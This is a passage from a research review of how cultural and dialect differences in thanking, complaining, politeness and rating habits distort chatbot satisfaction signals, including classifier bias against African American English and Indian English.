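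These habits of speech don't show that people in some cultures feel less grateful. Srirangarajan and colleagues compared surveys of adults in the United States and Japan. In both countries, people with a more grateful disposition were also more satisfied with their lives, less lonely and less stressed. The questions seem to measure a similar trait in both places, although matching correlations don't show that the average level is the same. Neither team measured feeling and expression together in the same people on the same occasion, which is necessary to calculate an expression rate. Floyd and colleagues came closest because they knew how many requests had been fulfilled, which developers usually can't tell from a chat log.

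### How directly people complain

The evidence about complaints is weaker than the evidence about thanks because most of it comes from small role-play studies.

Sauer (2000), in *Complaints*, describes one of the first studies to compare complaints across cultures, in which Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper compared Germans with Britons in 1981. They sorted complaints into eight levels, from hinting at the problem to openly condemning the person responsible. The Germans most often used level six, where the speaker says outright that the hearer did something and that it was bad. The Britons spread their complaints evenly over levels three to six. Requests showed a similar difference, with Britons mostly asking questions such as "Can you ...?" and Germans mostly using more direct forms.

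The ranking itself is open to dispute, though. On House and Kasper's scale, "Terrible, this stain won't ever come off" is less direct than "Did you wear my blouse by any chance?", because only the second mentions what the hearer may have done. Many people would call the first one blunter. The same problem would arise in chat logs, where "Terrible, this formula doesn't work" expresses more annoyance than "Did you check the formula?", but only the second refers to the chatbot. Two satisfaction classifiers could rank these remarks in opposite orders, each based on a sensible definition.

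Sauer's study had 42 participants: 14 native speakers of Canadian English, 14 native speakers of German, and 14 Germans who spoke advanced English. All responded aloud to the same 12 situations. Sauer divided what they said into naming the problem, asking for a repair, giving a justification and assigning blame, and rated how direct each part was. Participants also reported how frustrating they found each situation and whether they would have kept quiet in real life. The German and Canadian groups differed in how they perceived the situations and how they worded their complaints.

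The advanced learners, the most relevant group here, resembled the Canadians in some ways but kept many of their German habits when they complained in English. Olshtain and Weinbach (1993), in *Interlanguage Features of the Speech Act of Complaining*, also found that learners' complaints departed from native speakers' norms. The Korean engineer who writes to a chatbot in English may therefore complain quite differently from native speakers. Sauer's study had 14 people in each group, too few to estimate how large such differences are in a population, and it tested only one pair of languages.

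One response from the study shows how hard it can be to recognize a complaint. Asked to imagine a long wait in a restaurant, a Canadian said, "I'm just curious if the wine is on its way." Under a strict definition, this is only a question, because it doesn't state the problem or criticize anyone. Sauer counted it as a complaint because excluding hints would have made it impossible to compare how indirect the groups were. Developers face the same choice, since a classifier that counts only explicit displeasure will find fewer complaints from people who hint, but one that also counts hints will sometimes label a real question as a complaint.

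Researchers in the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, the largest in this field, studied requests and apologies in several languages, including Hebrew, German, Canadian French, Argentinian Spanish, and British and Australian English. This focus makes the project less helpful for understanding complaints, but requests are still relevant because many dissatisfied users simply ask for a revision. However, participants wrote down what they would say, and Sauer reviews evidence that this changes the result. In one comparison, written refusals were shorter than refusals over the telephone and contained less hedging and repetition. In another, people were more direct in writing than in a spoken role-play.

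This flaw may matter less for chat logs, since people usually type to chatbots. If people hedge less in writing than in speech, they may also complain more directly to a chatbot than spoken role-plays would suggest. Whether hedging drops by the same amount in every culture is unknown.

People may also complain differently online. Olshtain and Treger (2023) found that online complaints tended to be uncivil or aggressive, especially when the writers had no hope that the problem would be fixed. Chen lists similar findings about rudeness in a Hong Kong discussion forum, on a British news site, and in French, Czech and Arabic. Public arguments between strangers are a poor model for private conversations with software, where the user can immediately ask for a fix. Still, these findings suggest that people who are reserved in person may not be reserved on a screen.

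Many dissatisfied people don't complain. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a disappointing product: voice, which means complaining, and exit, which means leaving. Role-plays are badly suited to studying exit because the researcher asks participants to say something. Chat logs don't show whether a user who left without comment got what they needed or gave up. If dissatisfied users in one culture are more likely to leave without complaining than those in another, developers who treat an absence of complaints as a good sign will overestimate how satisfied that culture's users are.

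There are reasons to expect people in some cultures to speak up more readily than in others, but they don't establish how often people do so. Srirangarajan and colleagues report that Americans find some expression of anger more or less acceptable, whereas in Japan expressing anger out of frustration seems socially inappropriate because it disturbs harmony between people. They add that the Japanese evidence is complicated. A norm against showing anger also needn't suppress requests for revision, since a user can ask for a shorter answer without being angry.

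### What "very helpful" means, and what a seven means

Two people may also choose the same words and mean different things. Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, tested this with speakers of British and American English. In their first experiment, 23 people from Britain and 26 from the United States read short scenes. In one, Amy thanks her friend Lisa for some baking tips and says, "You've been very helpful." Participants marked on a sliding scale how helpful Amy had found the tips. The researchers varied the adjective, which appeared either alone or after "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" or "extremely".

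Because some people use more of a scale than others, the researchers converted each answer to a distance from that person's own average, measured in that person's own standard deviations. The effect of a modifier was then

effect = converted score with the modifier − converted score without it

The effect of "quite" on the adjective was 0.28 lower among the British participants than among those from the other country, while the effect of "very" was 0.28 higher. The other three modifiers showed no reliable difference, and both groups put all five in the same order of strength.

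These differences are modest. The p-values were 0.023 for "quite" and 0.032 for "very", and neither would pass a strict correction for testing five words. A single test of whether the pattern differed between countries gave stronger evidence (p = 0.006). British participants read "quite" as reliably weaker only before negative words such as "boring", which doesn't match the familiar advice that "quite good" is faint praise from a Briton. Their stronger reading of "very" was clearest before positive words such as "helpful", though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

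Machino and colleagues found little support for the idea that politeness norms explain the gap, with one nation discounting the other's good manners. In a second experiment, with 39 people, a narrator stated how helpful the tips were, so nobody had a reason to be polite. The difference for "very" disappeared, but the difference for "quite" remained. In a third, 40 people rated how polite each remark was. Britons and Americans largely agreed, and their remaining differences did not explain why they had interpreted the words differently in the first experiment.

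The researchers also built a mathematical model of a listener who works out what a speaker means. The listener assumes that the speaker picks words with the highest value of

U = a × (how informative the words are) + b × (how kind they are) − (the cost of saying them)

where a and b are the importance of informing and of being kind. The researchers fitted the model to the answers several times, each time letting different parts of it vary between the countries. Letting b vary, so that one nation cared more about kindness, didn't improve the fit. Letting the literal meaning of "quite" vary improved it considerably. Two standard criteria then disagreed about the best version. One favored letting everything differ, and the other, which penalizes complexity more heavily, favored a difference in "quite" alone. For a satisfaction classifier this is fairly good news, because the meaning of a particular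 word is easier to learn than a whole culture's manners. But the experiments tested how people interpret remarks, and they didn't measure how often Britons and Americans make them.

Numerical ratings avoid the ambiguity of words, but they can still be hard to interpret because people differ in response style, which is a habit of using scales in a certain way, such as avoiding the extremes, whatever the question is. Suppose two users both feel that one answer deserves nine out of ten and another deserves five. The first user gives those scores. The second moves every score halfway toward five, and so gives seven and five. If a developer counts eight or more as positive, the second user's ratings produce no positive label. If the developer had instead asked which answer was better, both users would have chosen the same one.

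*Sociodemographic Variation in Gratitude Using a Cross-National Analysis with 22 Countries* (Okuzono, Cowden and colleagues, 2025) reports how 202,898 people in nationally representative samples rated, from 0 to 10, their agreement that a list of everything they felt grateful for would be very long. Average agreement was highest in Indonesia (8.93) and lowest in Japan (5.81), with the United States at 8.14 and the United Kingdom at 7.41. It is hard to tell how much of this variation reflects real differences in gratitude and how much reflects differences in how people use the rating scale.

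Japanese respondents may actually feel less grateful. The researchers suggest religion as one explanation, because 77% of the Japanese sample never attended religious services, compared with about 5% of the Indonesian sample, and people who attended more often tended to report more gratitude. However, they also cite evidence that answers on 0–10 scales cluster around the middle in Asian countries, especially Japan. Translation could also have affected the answers, and in interviews during the survey's development, people in different countries seemed to understand some items differently. The averages alone aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributes. A developer who saw a low average rating for a chatbot in Japan would face the same uncertainty, and correcting for a supposed response style could erase real dissatisfaction.

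Star ratings are fully exposed to cultural differences in whether people favor the middle or the ends of a scale. Thumbs ratings have only two values, so nobody can pick the middle, but users still have to decide how good an answer must be to deserve a click. People who avoid the ends of a scale might not click at all. This is conjecture, and so is the idea that people who give middling scores in surveys would show the same tendency with a button they are free to ignore.

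### How much a national average can tell

National averages can stereotype individuals, because scores vary much more within countries than between them. In Okuzono and colleagues' survey, standard deviations within countries were mostly around 2 points or more, while most national averages lay within about 1 point of one another. If every country is weighted equally, the published averages and standard deviations imply that differences between countries account for about 8% of the total variation in scores, or about 5% without Japan. Even though the averages for Japan and the United States are far apart, a randomly chosen Japanese respondent would outscore a randomly chosen American a little under a quarter of the time, if the scores roughly followed bell curves.

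Some differences within a single place are larger than the 2.33-point gap between the United States and Japan. In Hong Kong, people who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 8.99 and those who never attended averaged 6.20, a gap of 2.79 points. Ethnic groups within a country can also differ. In one study that Srirangarajan and colleagues review, writing letters of appreciation raised life satisfaction more among white Americans than among Asian Americans, a difference that an American average would hide.

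How people complain depends on the situation as well as their cultural group. Hartley studied complaints in a seemingly uniform group, European-American students aged 18 to 25 at one Midwestern university. The students sometimes complained directly, but more often they softened the complaint, hinted at it or withheld it. Their choice depended on the other person's power, how well the two knew each other, gender, and the situation. A developer who assumed that Americans complain directly would misread many of these students.

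National rankings also tend to change from one study to the next. Okuzono and colleagues mention an earlier survey of 75 nations in which the United States had the highest average gratitude, but in their own data it came seventh out of 22. The studies asked different questions and recruited people in different ways, and some national samples in the earlier research were very small, including one of 20 people in Poland. The findings also don't always match stereotypes. In self-reports reviewed by Srirangarajan and colleagues, American men felt grateful less often than German men did and sometimes preferred to hide their gratitude.

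The averages are still relevant to a reward model, which learns from totals, but for these reasons a developer can't look up a country in a survey and apply a correction. The survey measured gratitude in general, the videos measured thanks among relatives and neighbors, and the role-plays measured complaints that a researcher had asked for. The complaint studies are also old. House and Kasper's data on British and German speakers date from before 1981, when people did not yet type complaints to chatbots, and younger generations may complain differently.

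## Whether people treat chatbots as they treat each other

Differences in how people thank one another and complain affect chat logs only if users carry these habits over to chatbots, at least partly. If everyone thanked chatbots half as often as they thank people, a group that says thank you twice as often as another would still produce twice as many positive labels. The difference would disappear only if the groups treated chatbots alike, for instance because hardly anyone bothered to be polite to them.

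### Manners toward a desktop computer

The best-known reason to expect social habits to carry over to chatbots is a 1990s theory called "computers are social actors". Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know a computer isn't a person.

In an experiment published in 1994, 30 Stanford students studied facts on a computer and took a test. The screen then showed them their results, along with praise for the computer's teaching. Ten students rated the computer on the same machine, ten on an identical machine in another room, and ten on paper. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other one. People tend to rate an interviewer more kindly when that interviewer is the one asking, and the students seemed to treat the computer the same way. According to *Mobile Health Interventions*, the students later denied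 having been polite. Chatbot users also address their thanks to the machine that did the work, so some of those thanks could reflect courtesy rather than satisfaction.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the two computer conditions with 132 people in the Netherlands and did not replicate the result. The average rating was 5.7 in both conditions. The original gap was about 1.5 standard deviations, and the new data rule out anything close to that, though they are compatible with a gap of up to about 0.3.

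Heyselaar suspects that the original effect depended on novelty, since few people in the early 1990s had ever interacted socially with a computer. If so, politeness toward chatbots may also fade. Alternatively, the Dutch participants may have assumed the two computers shared data and so been polite to both.

We can't learn much about chatbots from either experiment, because Nass and colleagues deliberately used a computer with few human features, which didn't even call itself "I". Chatbots hold conversations, and *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* cites work that ranks interactive language among the strongest triggers of social behavior. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a middle position, in which people may develop separate habits for dealing with machines as they gain experience. Those habits might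 still differ between cultures, but we couldn't learn how from studies of dinner-table conversation.

### What users write to chatbots

Most users leave out courtesies. For *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the tone of about 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai from April and May 2026. It labeled 81.5% of them blunt, 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential. Since "rude" was a separate label, "blunt" presumably means plain requests without courtesies. The researchers refined the instructions for each measure on only ten public conversations, and privacy rules kept them from checking the labels against the Claude conversations.

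These figures don't show that people are blunter with chatbots than with each other, because people often skip courtesies with their families too, as Floyd and colleagues' videos showed. Direct comparisons are more informative. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people soften their words for humans but not for machines. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn with 1,684 participants, whose politeness declined faster during a session with an AI than with a human. Giving the AI a human-like avatar slowed the decline.

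People may also be getting less polite to chatbots. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 English messages to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of requests with a politeness marker, such as "please", fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. Purely social messages, such as greetings and thanks, fell from 23 to 16, which could easily be chance.

This decline doesn't necessarily mean that individuals become less polite as they get used to chatbots. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024 and found that their habits barely changed. The user population as a whole changed about three times as much, because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. The study didn't measure politeness, but newcomers could also explain the decline among ChatGPT users, as Šekrst and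 Karlić acknowledge. Their data also include only conversations that users chose to share publicly. The trends were reversed in a preliminary sample linked to a Reddit forum where people discuss prompting techniques.

Evidence from how politeness changes within a conversation is mixed. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) analyzed 295,000 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset collected from a website that offered free access to many chatbots in 2023. Users wrote "please" more often in their second message than in their first, but its use then declined. Thanks became more common after the first message and typically came in the last one. Schneider and colleagues suggest that users start out treating the chatbot as a machine and begin to treat it more like a person after reading a fluent reply. A simpler explanation for the rise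 in thanks is that users have nothing to be thankful for before the first answer.

None of these figures compares countries or languages. Schneider and colleagues kept only English conversations. Šekrst and Karlić did the same, and they warn that only recording whether a message contains a politeness marker would work badly for Japanese and Korean, whose grammar expresses levels of politeness. The Claude data look more promising because they cover 153 countries and nearly every conversation has a politeness label, but a table of politeness by country would still leave a basic problem.

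### Why the task matters

People use chatbots for different things, and some tasks invite more thanks than others. Suppose users in two countries have identical manners. In both, they say thank you in 1% of coding conversations and 5% of personal ones. If coding makes up 80% of conversations in the first country and 20% in the second, the overall rates are

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%

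The second country would look more than twice as grateful, even though its users behave the same way. These numbers are invented, but usage does vary between countries. Shao and colleagues compared 19 countries using an index of how prepared each government is for AI. In better-prepared countries, users more often asked the chatbot to explain things (a correlation of 0.54) and less often used its output unchanged (−0.46). A user who asks for an explanation writes another message and so has another chance to say thanks, while one who just copies the answer may write nothing more.

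The task also affects how long a conversation lasts and how often something goes wrong. In the Claude data, conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones. About half of all conversations hit an obstacle, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and debugging was among the tasks where obstacles were common. Users in a country with many programmers could therefore complain more just because they do more debugging.

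None of the politeness counts above compares countries while controlling for task. Researchers could do this by comparing users within the same kind of task, or by calculating what each country's rate would be if all countries had the same mix of tasks. In the example, an even split between coding and personal conversations gives 3% for both countries. Broad categories would still hide some differences, since "coding" includes both a student's homework and a professional's late-night emergency. The adjustment could also remove a real cultural effect if culture influences which tasks people bring to a chatbot.

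Differences between products cause similar problems. Hicke and Tomlinson found that by the end of their study period, users wanted text written for them in 55.3% of WildChat conversations but only 11.6% of Copilot ones. WildChat also contained unusually many skilled users and automated prompts. The WildChat users of one country and the Copilot users of another would therefore be very different groups. Input method may also matter. Mehta and colleagues mention a 25-person experiment in which users were more polite when speaking to ChatGPT than when typing.

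### How tone changes the answer

People's manners can affect the help they get, even when they want help with the same task. Elsweiler and colleagues studied this in conversations about cooking, starting with 30 native English speakers from Britain and the United States who followed recipes with help from a person posing as a chat assistant. Sixteen were "hyper-efficient" and tended to write things like "next". Seven were polite and engaged, six asked many questions while staying moderately polite, and one was extremely polite. They were all cooking and all spoke English, so neither language nor the broad type of task explains the differences.

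The researchers then simulated 18,000 conversations in which one language model played the user and another the assistant. They gave the simulated users these four styles and added an impolite one. The table shows how many distinct pieces of information each assistant model gave per recipe step.

| User's style | DeepSeek | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-seeking | 2.16 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
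| Hyper-polite | 2.03 | 2.11 | 1.93 |
| Polite and engaged | 1.87 | 2.03 | 1.68 |
| Impolite | 1.73 | 2.11 | 1.63 |
| Hyper-efficient | 1.59 | 1.87 | 1.46 |

Engagement-seeking users, who ask many questions, received 21% to 38% more information than hyper-efficient users, in answers that were 63% to 89% longer. Rudeness seems to have reduced the information users received less than brevity did, since impolite users got more than hyper-efficient ones from all three models. However, part of the gap may reflect fewer questions, because users could ask up to two per step and the hyper-efficient ones were more inclined to move on. The models were small, and Elsweiler and colleagues didn't measure satisfaction, so a hurried cook might well prefer the shorter answer.

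Mehta and colleagues tested whether the best tone depends on the language. Their collection of prompts, PLUM, contains 500 requests each in English, Hindi and Spanish, divided equally among five tones. One tone is a plain command, such as "Explain quantum entanglement", and another is a deferential request that first apologizes for the bother. They sent the requests to five models with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after an impolite one, which produced 22,500 answers. Software scored each answer from 0 to 1 on eight qualities, including coherence, depth, conciseness and readability, and averaged the eight scores. The figures below are averages over the five models, calculated from the study's results.

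| Tone of request | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Deferential | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Blunt challenge | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Condescending | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |
| Plain command | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |

Plain commands scored highest in English, deferential requests in Hindi and blunt challenges in Spanish. But the differences between tones were statistically reliable only in Spanish (p = 0.001, compared with 0.21 in English and 0.49 in Hindi). In English, the tone of the earlier conversation mattered more, and answers scored 0.03 higher after a polite exchange than after an impolite one.

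Mehta and colleagues think the Spanish result reflects a culture that accepts direct, expressive speech. That is conjecture, because they didn't ask Spanish speakers which answers they preferred. The scoring also relied on a grammar checker and a readability formula designed for English, so the lower scores in Hindi and Spanish don't necessarily mean worse answers.

Other studies disagree about whether courtesy improves results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts work by Yin and colleagues, in which rude prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese often led to worse results, with a study by Dobariya and Kumar, in which rude prompts did slightly better. It concludes that the link between tone and quality is not stable from one generation of models to the next. An adjustment for tone that worked for an older chatbot might therefore be wrong for a newer one.

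### Two effects in one signal

If a user's tone changes how well a chatbot answers, a difference in thanks between two groups no longer reflects only how they express satisfaction. Suppose a chatbot satisfies 60% of a polite group's requests but 50% of a blunt group's, because it gives blunt users less complete answers. Satisfied users say thank you 10% of the time in the polite group and 5% in the blunt one, so the chatbot is thanked for 6% of the polite group's requests and 2.5% of the blunt group's. A developer who assumed that both groups were equally satisfied would multiply the blunt group's thanks by 2.4 to correct for its reticence, when the right factor is 2, and the extra correction would hide the worse service.

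The developer could also correct too little. If blunt users prefer the short answers they get, they may be more satisfied than the polite group.

Users who ask engaged, friendly questions tend to get longer answers, and they may also be the ones who say thank you. A reward model could then learn that length pleases people, even if these users would have thanked the chatbot for a short answer too. This is conjecture, but it would be a familiar case of confounding, in which the user's style affects both the length of the answer and the thanks, so the length appears to cause the thanks. The model has access to the user's request and could in principle adjust for its style, but it would need enough examples of friendly users who got short answers and blunt users who got long ones.

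Researchers could separate the two effects by showing every group the same answers, whatever tone its members normally use. Ordinary chat logs don't allow this comparison, because each user sees only the answer to their own message.

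## How software misreads tone across dialects and languages

Two users who are equally pleased with an answer, and say so, can get different labels if the satisfaction classifier handles one user's way of talking better than the other's. The most direct evidence is a small study that compares users' messages to ChatGPT with their own reports of dissatisfaction. Most other evidence comes from related tasks, in which software labels text as angry, offensive, positive or sarcastic.

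### Anger and African American English

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), Dorn, Chance and colleagues tested how well emotion-recognition software works on African American English (AAE). They collected 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014 and scored each for its density of AAE features, such as the habitual "be" in "I be out every Friday". Twelve people labeled seven emotions, including anger and joy, in 875 of the tweets, about half of which were dense in AAE features. Three of the twelve were African Americans fluent in AAE, and only their labels counted for the dense tweets, because outsiders often misjudge what such tweets express.

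The false-positive rate for anger is the share of tweets without anger that a model labels as angry. The table compares AAE with what the study calls General American English on this rate and on the rate at which models missed joy. It covers the four models that performed best overall.

| Model | False anger, AAE relative to General American | Missed joy, AAE relative to General American |
|---|---|---|
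| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 times | 4.0 times |
| Latimer | 2.6 times | 3.5 times |
| RoBERTa GoEmotions | 2.3 times | not given |
| SpanEmo | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |

In tweets that had no anger, SpanEmo, a popular classifier based on the older language model BERT, wrongly detected it in 25% of those in General American and 60% of those in AAE. GPT-4o-mini had a much lower false alarm rate, about 12% on average, but the gap between dialects was proportionally larger. Latimer, a version of GPT that its developers trained further on oral histories and other community texts, did only slightly better.

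SpanEmo's rates are probably inflated because Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present if the software gave it a score of just 0.05. A stricter cutoff would have produced fewer false alarms in both dialects. But the cutoff can't explain the whole gap, because the GPT-based models don't use it and had the highest ratios.

The errors also tend to go in one direction. GPT-4o-mini, Latimer and SpanEmo missed more joy in AAE and were less likely to detect joy where there was none. If a satisfaction classifier made similar errors, it would record too many complaints and too little approval from AAE speakers. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

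Swearing explains part of the problem. In AAE, "ass" can simply add emphasis, as in "some random-ass bar". Features like this had more influence on the models and the nine annotators who didn't speak AAE than on the three who did. The models also agreed more closely with the nine on joy, anger and disgust. A developer who checked a classifier against annotators unfamiliar with AAE could therefore find good agreement and miss the problem, because both would be making the same mistake.

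Dorn and colleagues also ran several models on the full collection and linked the tweets to census data. The models predicted more anger in neighborhoods with a larger share of Black residents (a median correlation of 0.27) and less in neighborhoods with a larger share of White residents (−0.51). These correlations are weaker evidence than the false positives. They don't prove that the models were wrong, since nobody labeled the 2.7 million tweets and people in some neighborhoods may have written more angrily. The analysis also left out the GPT-based models and included two that did very poorly on the labeled sample.

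Even that evidence rests on three people's judgment, and most of the AAE tweets had labels from only one or two of them. These annotators generally found more emotion than the others did, so they probably weren't unusually reluctant to label a tweet angry. How far the result applies to chatbots is more uncertain. The tweets are over a decade old and come from one city, and anger at a landlord, for example, is different from dissatisfaction with a chatbot's answer. A classifier built to detect that dissatisfaction might not respond to some of the cues that caused errors in these models.

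### How annotators pass on a misreading

Six years earlier, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported a similar problem in software that flags offensive language. Perspective, a publicly available tool, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

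Sap and colleagues traced this kind of error to the training data. In two widely used collections of labeled tweets, annotators more often chose "offensive" or "abusive" for tweets with words typical of AAE (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). The researchers trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English. The second wrongly flagged 26% and 4.5% as abusive. Among tweets by people who had reported their own race, the first classifier flagged Black users' tweets about 1.5 times as often as White users' tweets. That comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets were equally offensive.

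An experiment with 1,351 tweets showed that people's labels for the same words depend on who they think is speaking. When annotators saw only the text, they rated AAE tweets as potentially offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. When they also saw the likely dialect, the figure fell to 33.1%. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and the experiment doesn't establish which ratings were right.

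These classifiers were small and predate modern chatbots, but newer models may still have the same problem. A researcher who worked on the sentiment tests described below writes for Australia's ADM+S Centre that a recent survey found large language models more likely to classify a text as hateful if it is in African American English.

### Mild opinions and sarcasm in other Englishes

Software may handle emphatic opinions equally well in different varieties of English and still struggle with mild ones. In *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English*, Srirag, Painter and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models to separate positive from negative Google reviews, using each reviewer's star rating as the correct label. The table shows average F1 scores.

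| Where the reviewed places are | 1 star or 5 stars | 2 stars or 4 stars |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 93.5% | 86.5% |
| Australia | 97.2% | 81.8% |
| United Kingdom | 96.9% | 84.2% |
| India | 95.0% | 75.6% |

The models did slightly better with Indian English than with American English on extreme reviews, but much worse on moderate ones. A shortage of Indian reviews can't be the reason, because the researchers trained the models separately for each country and had more moderate reviews from India than from anywhere else.

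The mix of ratings may explain some of the gap. Only about 15% of the moderate Indian reviews were negative, compared with 32% of the American ones, and this F1 score weights both classes equally, so errors on a few negative reviews can lower it disproportionately. Indian and British reviewers may also mean different things by four stars. Whether the pattern holds in chat logs is conjecture, but if it does, a classifier would recognize "Amazing!" from almost anyone and be less reliable when an Indian user wrote that an answer was acceptable.

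Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *BESSTIE*. They hired one native speaker each of Australian, British and Indian English to label Google reviews with moderate ratings and Reddit comments, then trained nine models, including some with tens of billions of parameters. The average F1 score for sentiment in the reviews was 0.94 for Australian English, 0.86 for British English and 0.64 for Indian English. In the Reddit comments, it was 0.78 for both Australian and British English and 0.69 for Indian English.

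A few weak models pulled these averages down. The best model, Mistral Small, averaged 0.91 on reviews across the three varieties, so its score for Indian English must have been at least 0.73. The researchers examined some of Mistral's errors and counted 97 dialect features in 90 Indian examples, compared with 9 in 70 Australian ones. They suggest that dialect is a major obstacle, but they didn't count these features in the texts that Mistral classified correctly, which might contain just as many.

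Sarcasm is harder still. A sarcastic remark implies the opposite of what it states, and the implied meaning may depend on knowledge specific to one country or region (Singh, Srirag and Joshi, 2025). In *BESSTIE*, the average F1 scores for sarcasm were only 0.62 in Australian English, 0.58 in British and 0.56 in Indian. These scores are a poor basis for comparing the varieties, because 42% of the Australian comments were sarcastic and only 13% of the Indian ones. Training Mistral on sarcasm from one country also made it worse at recognizing sarcasm from the others. A classifier might label "Great, another formula that doesn't work" as praise, and training it on examples from one community to fix this could make the same mistake more likely elsewhere.

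Native speakers from the same country also disagree about sarcasm, because some remarks are ambiguous. When a second annotator labeled 50 texts from each variety, agreement on sarcasm (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.47 to 0.63.

### What users wrote and what they reported

The studies of tweets and Reddit comments rely on other people's judgments of what a writer felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead uses conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. It labels the user's next message after each marked answer as dissatisfied, regardless of its content, and tests whether software can find these messages.

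Fifty of the 157 English conversations ended right after an answer that the user had marked, so they had no next message and the researchers had to exclude them. A satisfaction classifier would miss these conversations too.

The remaining 107 English conversations contained 824 messages, and users were dissatisfied in 17.8% of them. Each method ranked the messages by how likely the user was to be dissatisfied, and the researchers scored the rankings by average precision. A random ranking would score about 17.8% and a perfect one 100%. The best methods scored about 33%, so the messages contained only a little information about dissatisfaction.

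GPT-5.1, which is closest to the prompted language models that developers now use, scored only about 26% from the user's message alone. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.1, because it gave yes-or-no answers and so couldn't rank messages finely. A small BERT model scored 33.1% from the user's message and 32.0% from the chatbot's answer alone. For that model, at least, the user's message was barely more informative than the answer it replied to.

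Some of the methods used anomaly detection, which converts each message into a list of numbers and looks for messages unlike the rest. In English, these methods usually improved when they also had the user's previous message, perhaps because a sudden change in style can signal annoyance. For example, one user asked how to uninstall a program and then, after an unhelpful answer, wrote "Isnt there other way to delete it". The table shows average precision for the best of these methods.

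| Language | Conversations | Random ranking | Message alone | With previous message | With chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 107 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 32.8% | 27.5% |
| Polish | 20 | 13.2% | 15.9% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| Spanish | 6 | 20.7% | 25.6% | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Japanese | 26 | 26.1% | 31.7% | 30.7% | 35.4% |

Including the previous message made little difference in Polish or Japanese. In Spanish it raised the score by 5 points, but with a different model converting the text into numbers, it lowered the score by 15. Such swings are unsurprising in a sample with only six dissatisfied messages. Including the chatbot's answer helped more in all three languages, though in Polish the answer alone scored 32.8%, so most of the improvement there had little to do with the user's words.

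Saito and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory and say that they can't separate the effects of language and culture from those of sample size. The data sources also differed, since they collected the Japanese conversations from crowdworkers and took those in the other three languages from an existing dataset. The study therefore doesn't show that Japanese or Polish users hide their dissatisfaction better, but it gives developers a reason not to assume that a cue they found in English will work in other languages.

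Repeated requests are an unreliable cue to satisfaction. One English-speaking user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, got them, marked the answer as dissatisfying and wrote "5 more". A classifier that treats similar follow-up requests as a good sign, as *BoRP* does, would probably count this answer as satisfying. A Japanese user looking for a television series also repeated a request, writing "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television." Many classifiers would label this a complaint, but the user hadn't marked the previous answer as dissatisfying.

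Saito and colleagues suggest that dissatisfaction may be less explicit in Japanese, citing research in which Japanese speakers disclosed less about themselves than English speakers. This explanation doesn't fit the example very well, because the user objected openly but didn't report dissatisfaction. One message can't establish a cultural pattern, and different users also labeled similar English messages differently.

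Knowing how a particular person judges answers may help. In the Chinese-language conversations where users rated every answer, Wang and colleagues gave a language model a summary of each user's ratings on other kinds of task. For a subset of 20 users, the model's F1 score for finding dissatisfying answers rose from 0.05 to 0.35. The model's input didn't include the users' reactions, but the result suggests that some apparent cultural differences could be individual ones.

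### Taking ritual politeness literally

A classifier can interpret the words of a message correctly and still get its meaning wrong. In the Persian custom of taarof, people make offers they may not expect others to accept and decline things they may want. A taxi driver might say "Be my guest this time", and the passenger is expected to insist on paying. An employee whose boss offers coffee is expected to decline at first. Suppose a chatbot offered to draft a second condolence letter and an Iranian user replied, "No, I've troubled you enough." That could be a real refusal or a polite one, and software that took it literally might record a rejection.

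*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 450 role-play scenarios set in Iran. Taarof was culturally expected in about 70% of them, and a direct response was better in the rest. GPT-4 judged whether each response met the expectation for its scenario. The researchers took these expectations from published work on Persian culture, and native speakers reviewed them. GPT-4's judgments agreed with human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50.

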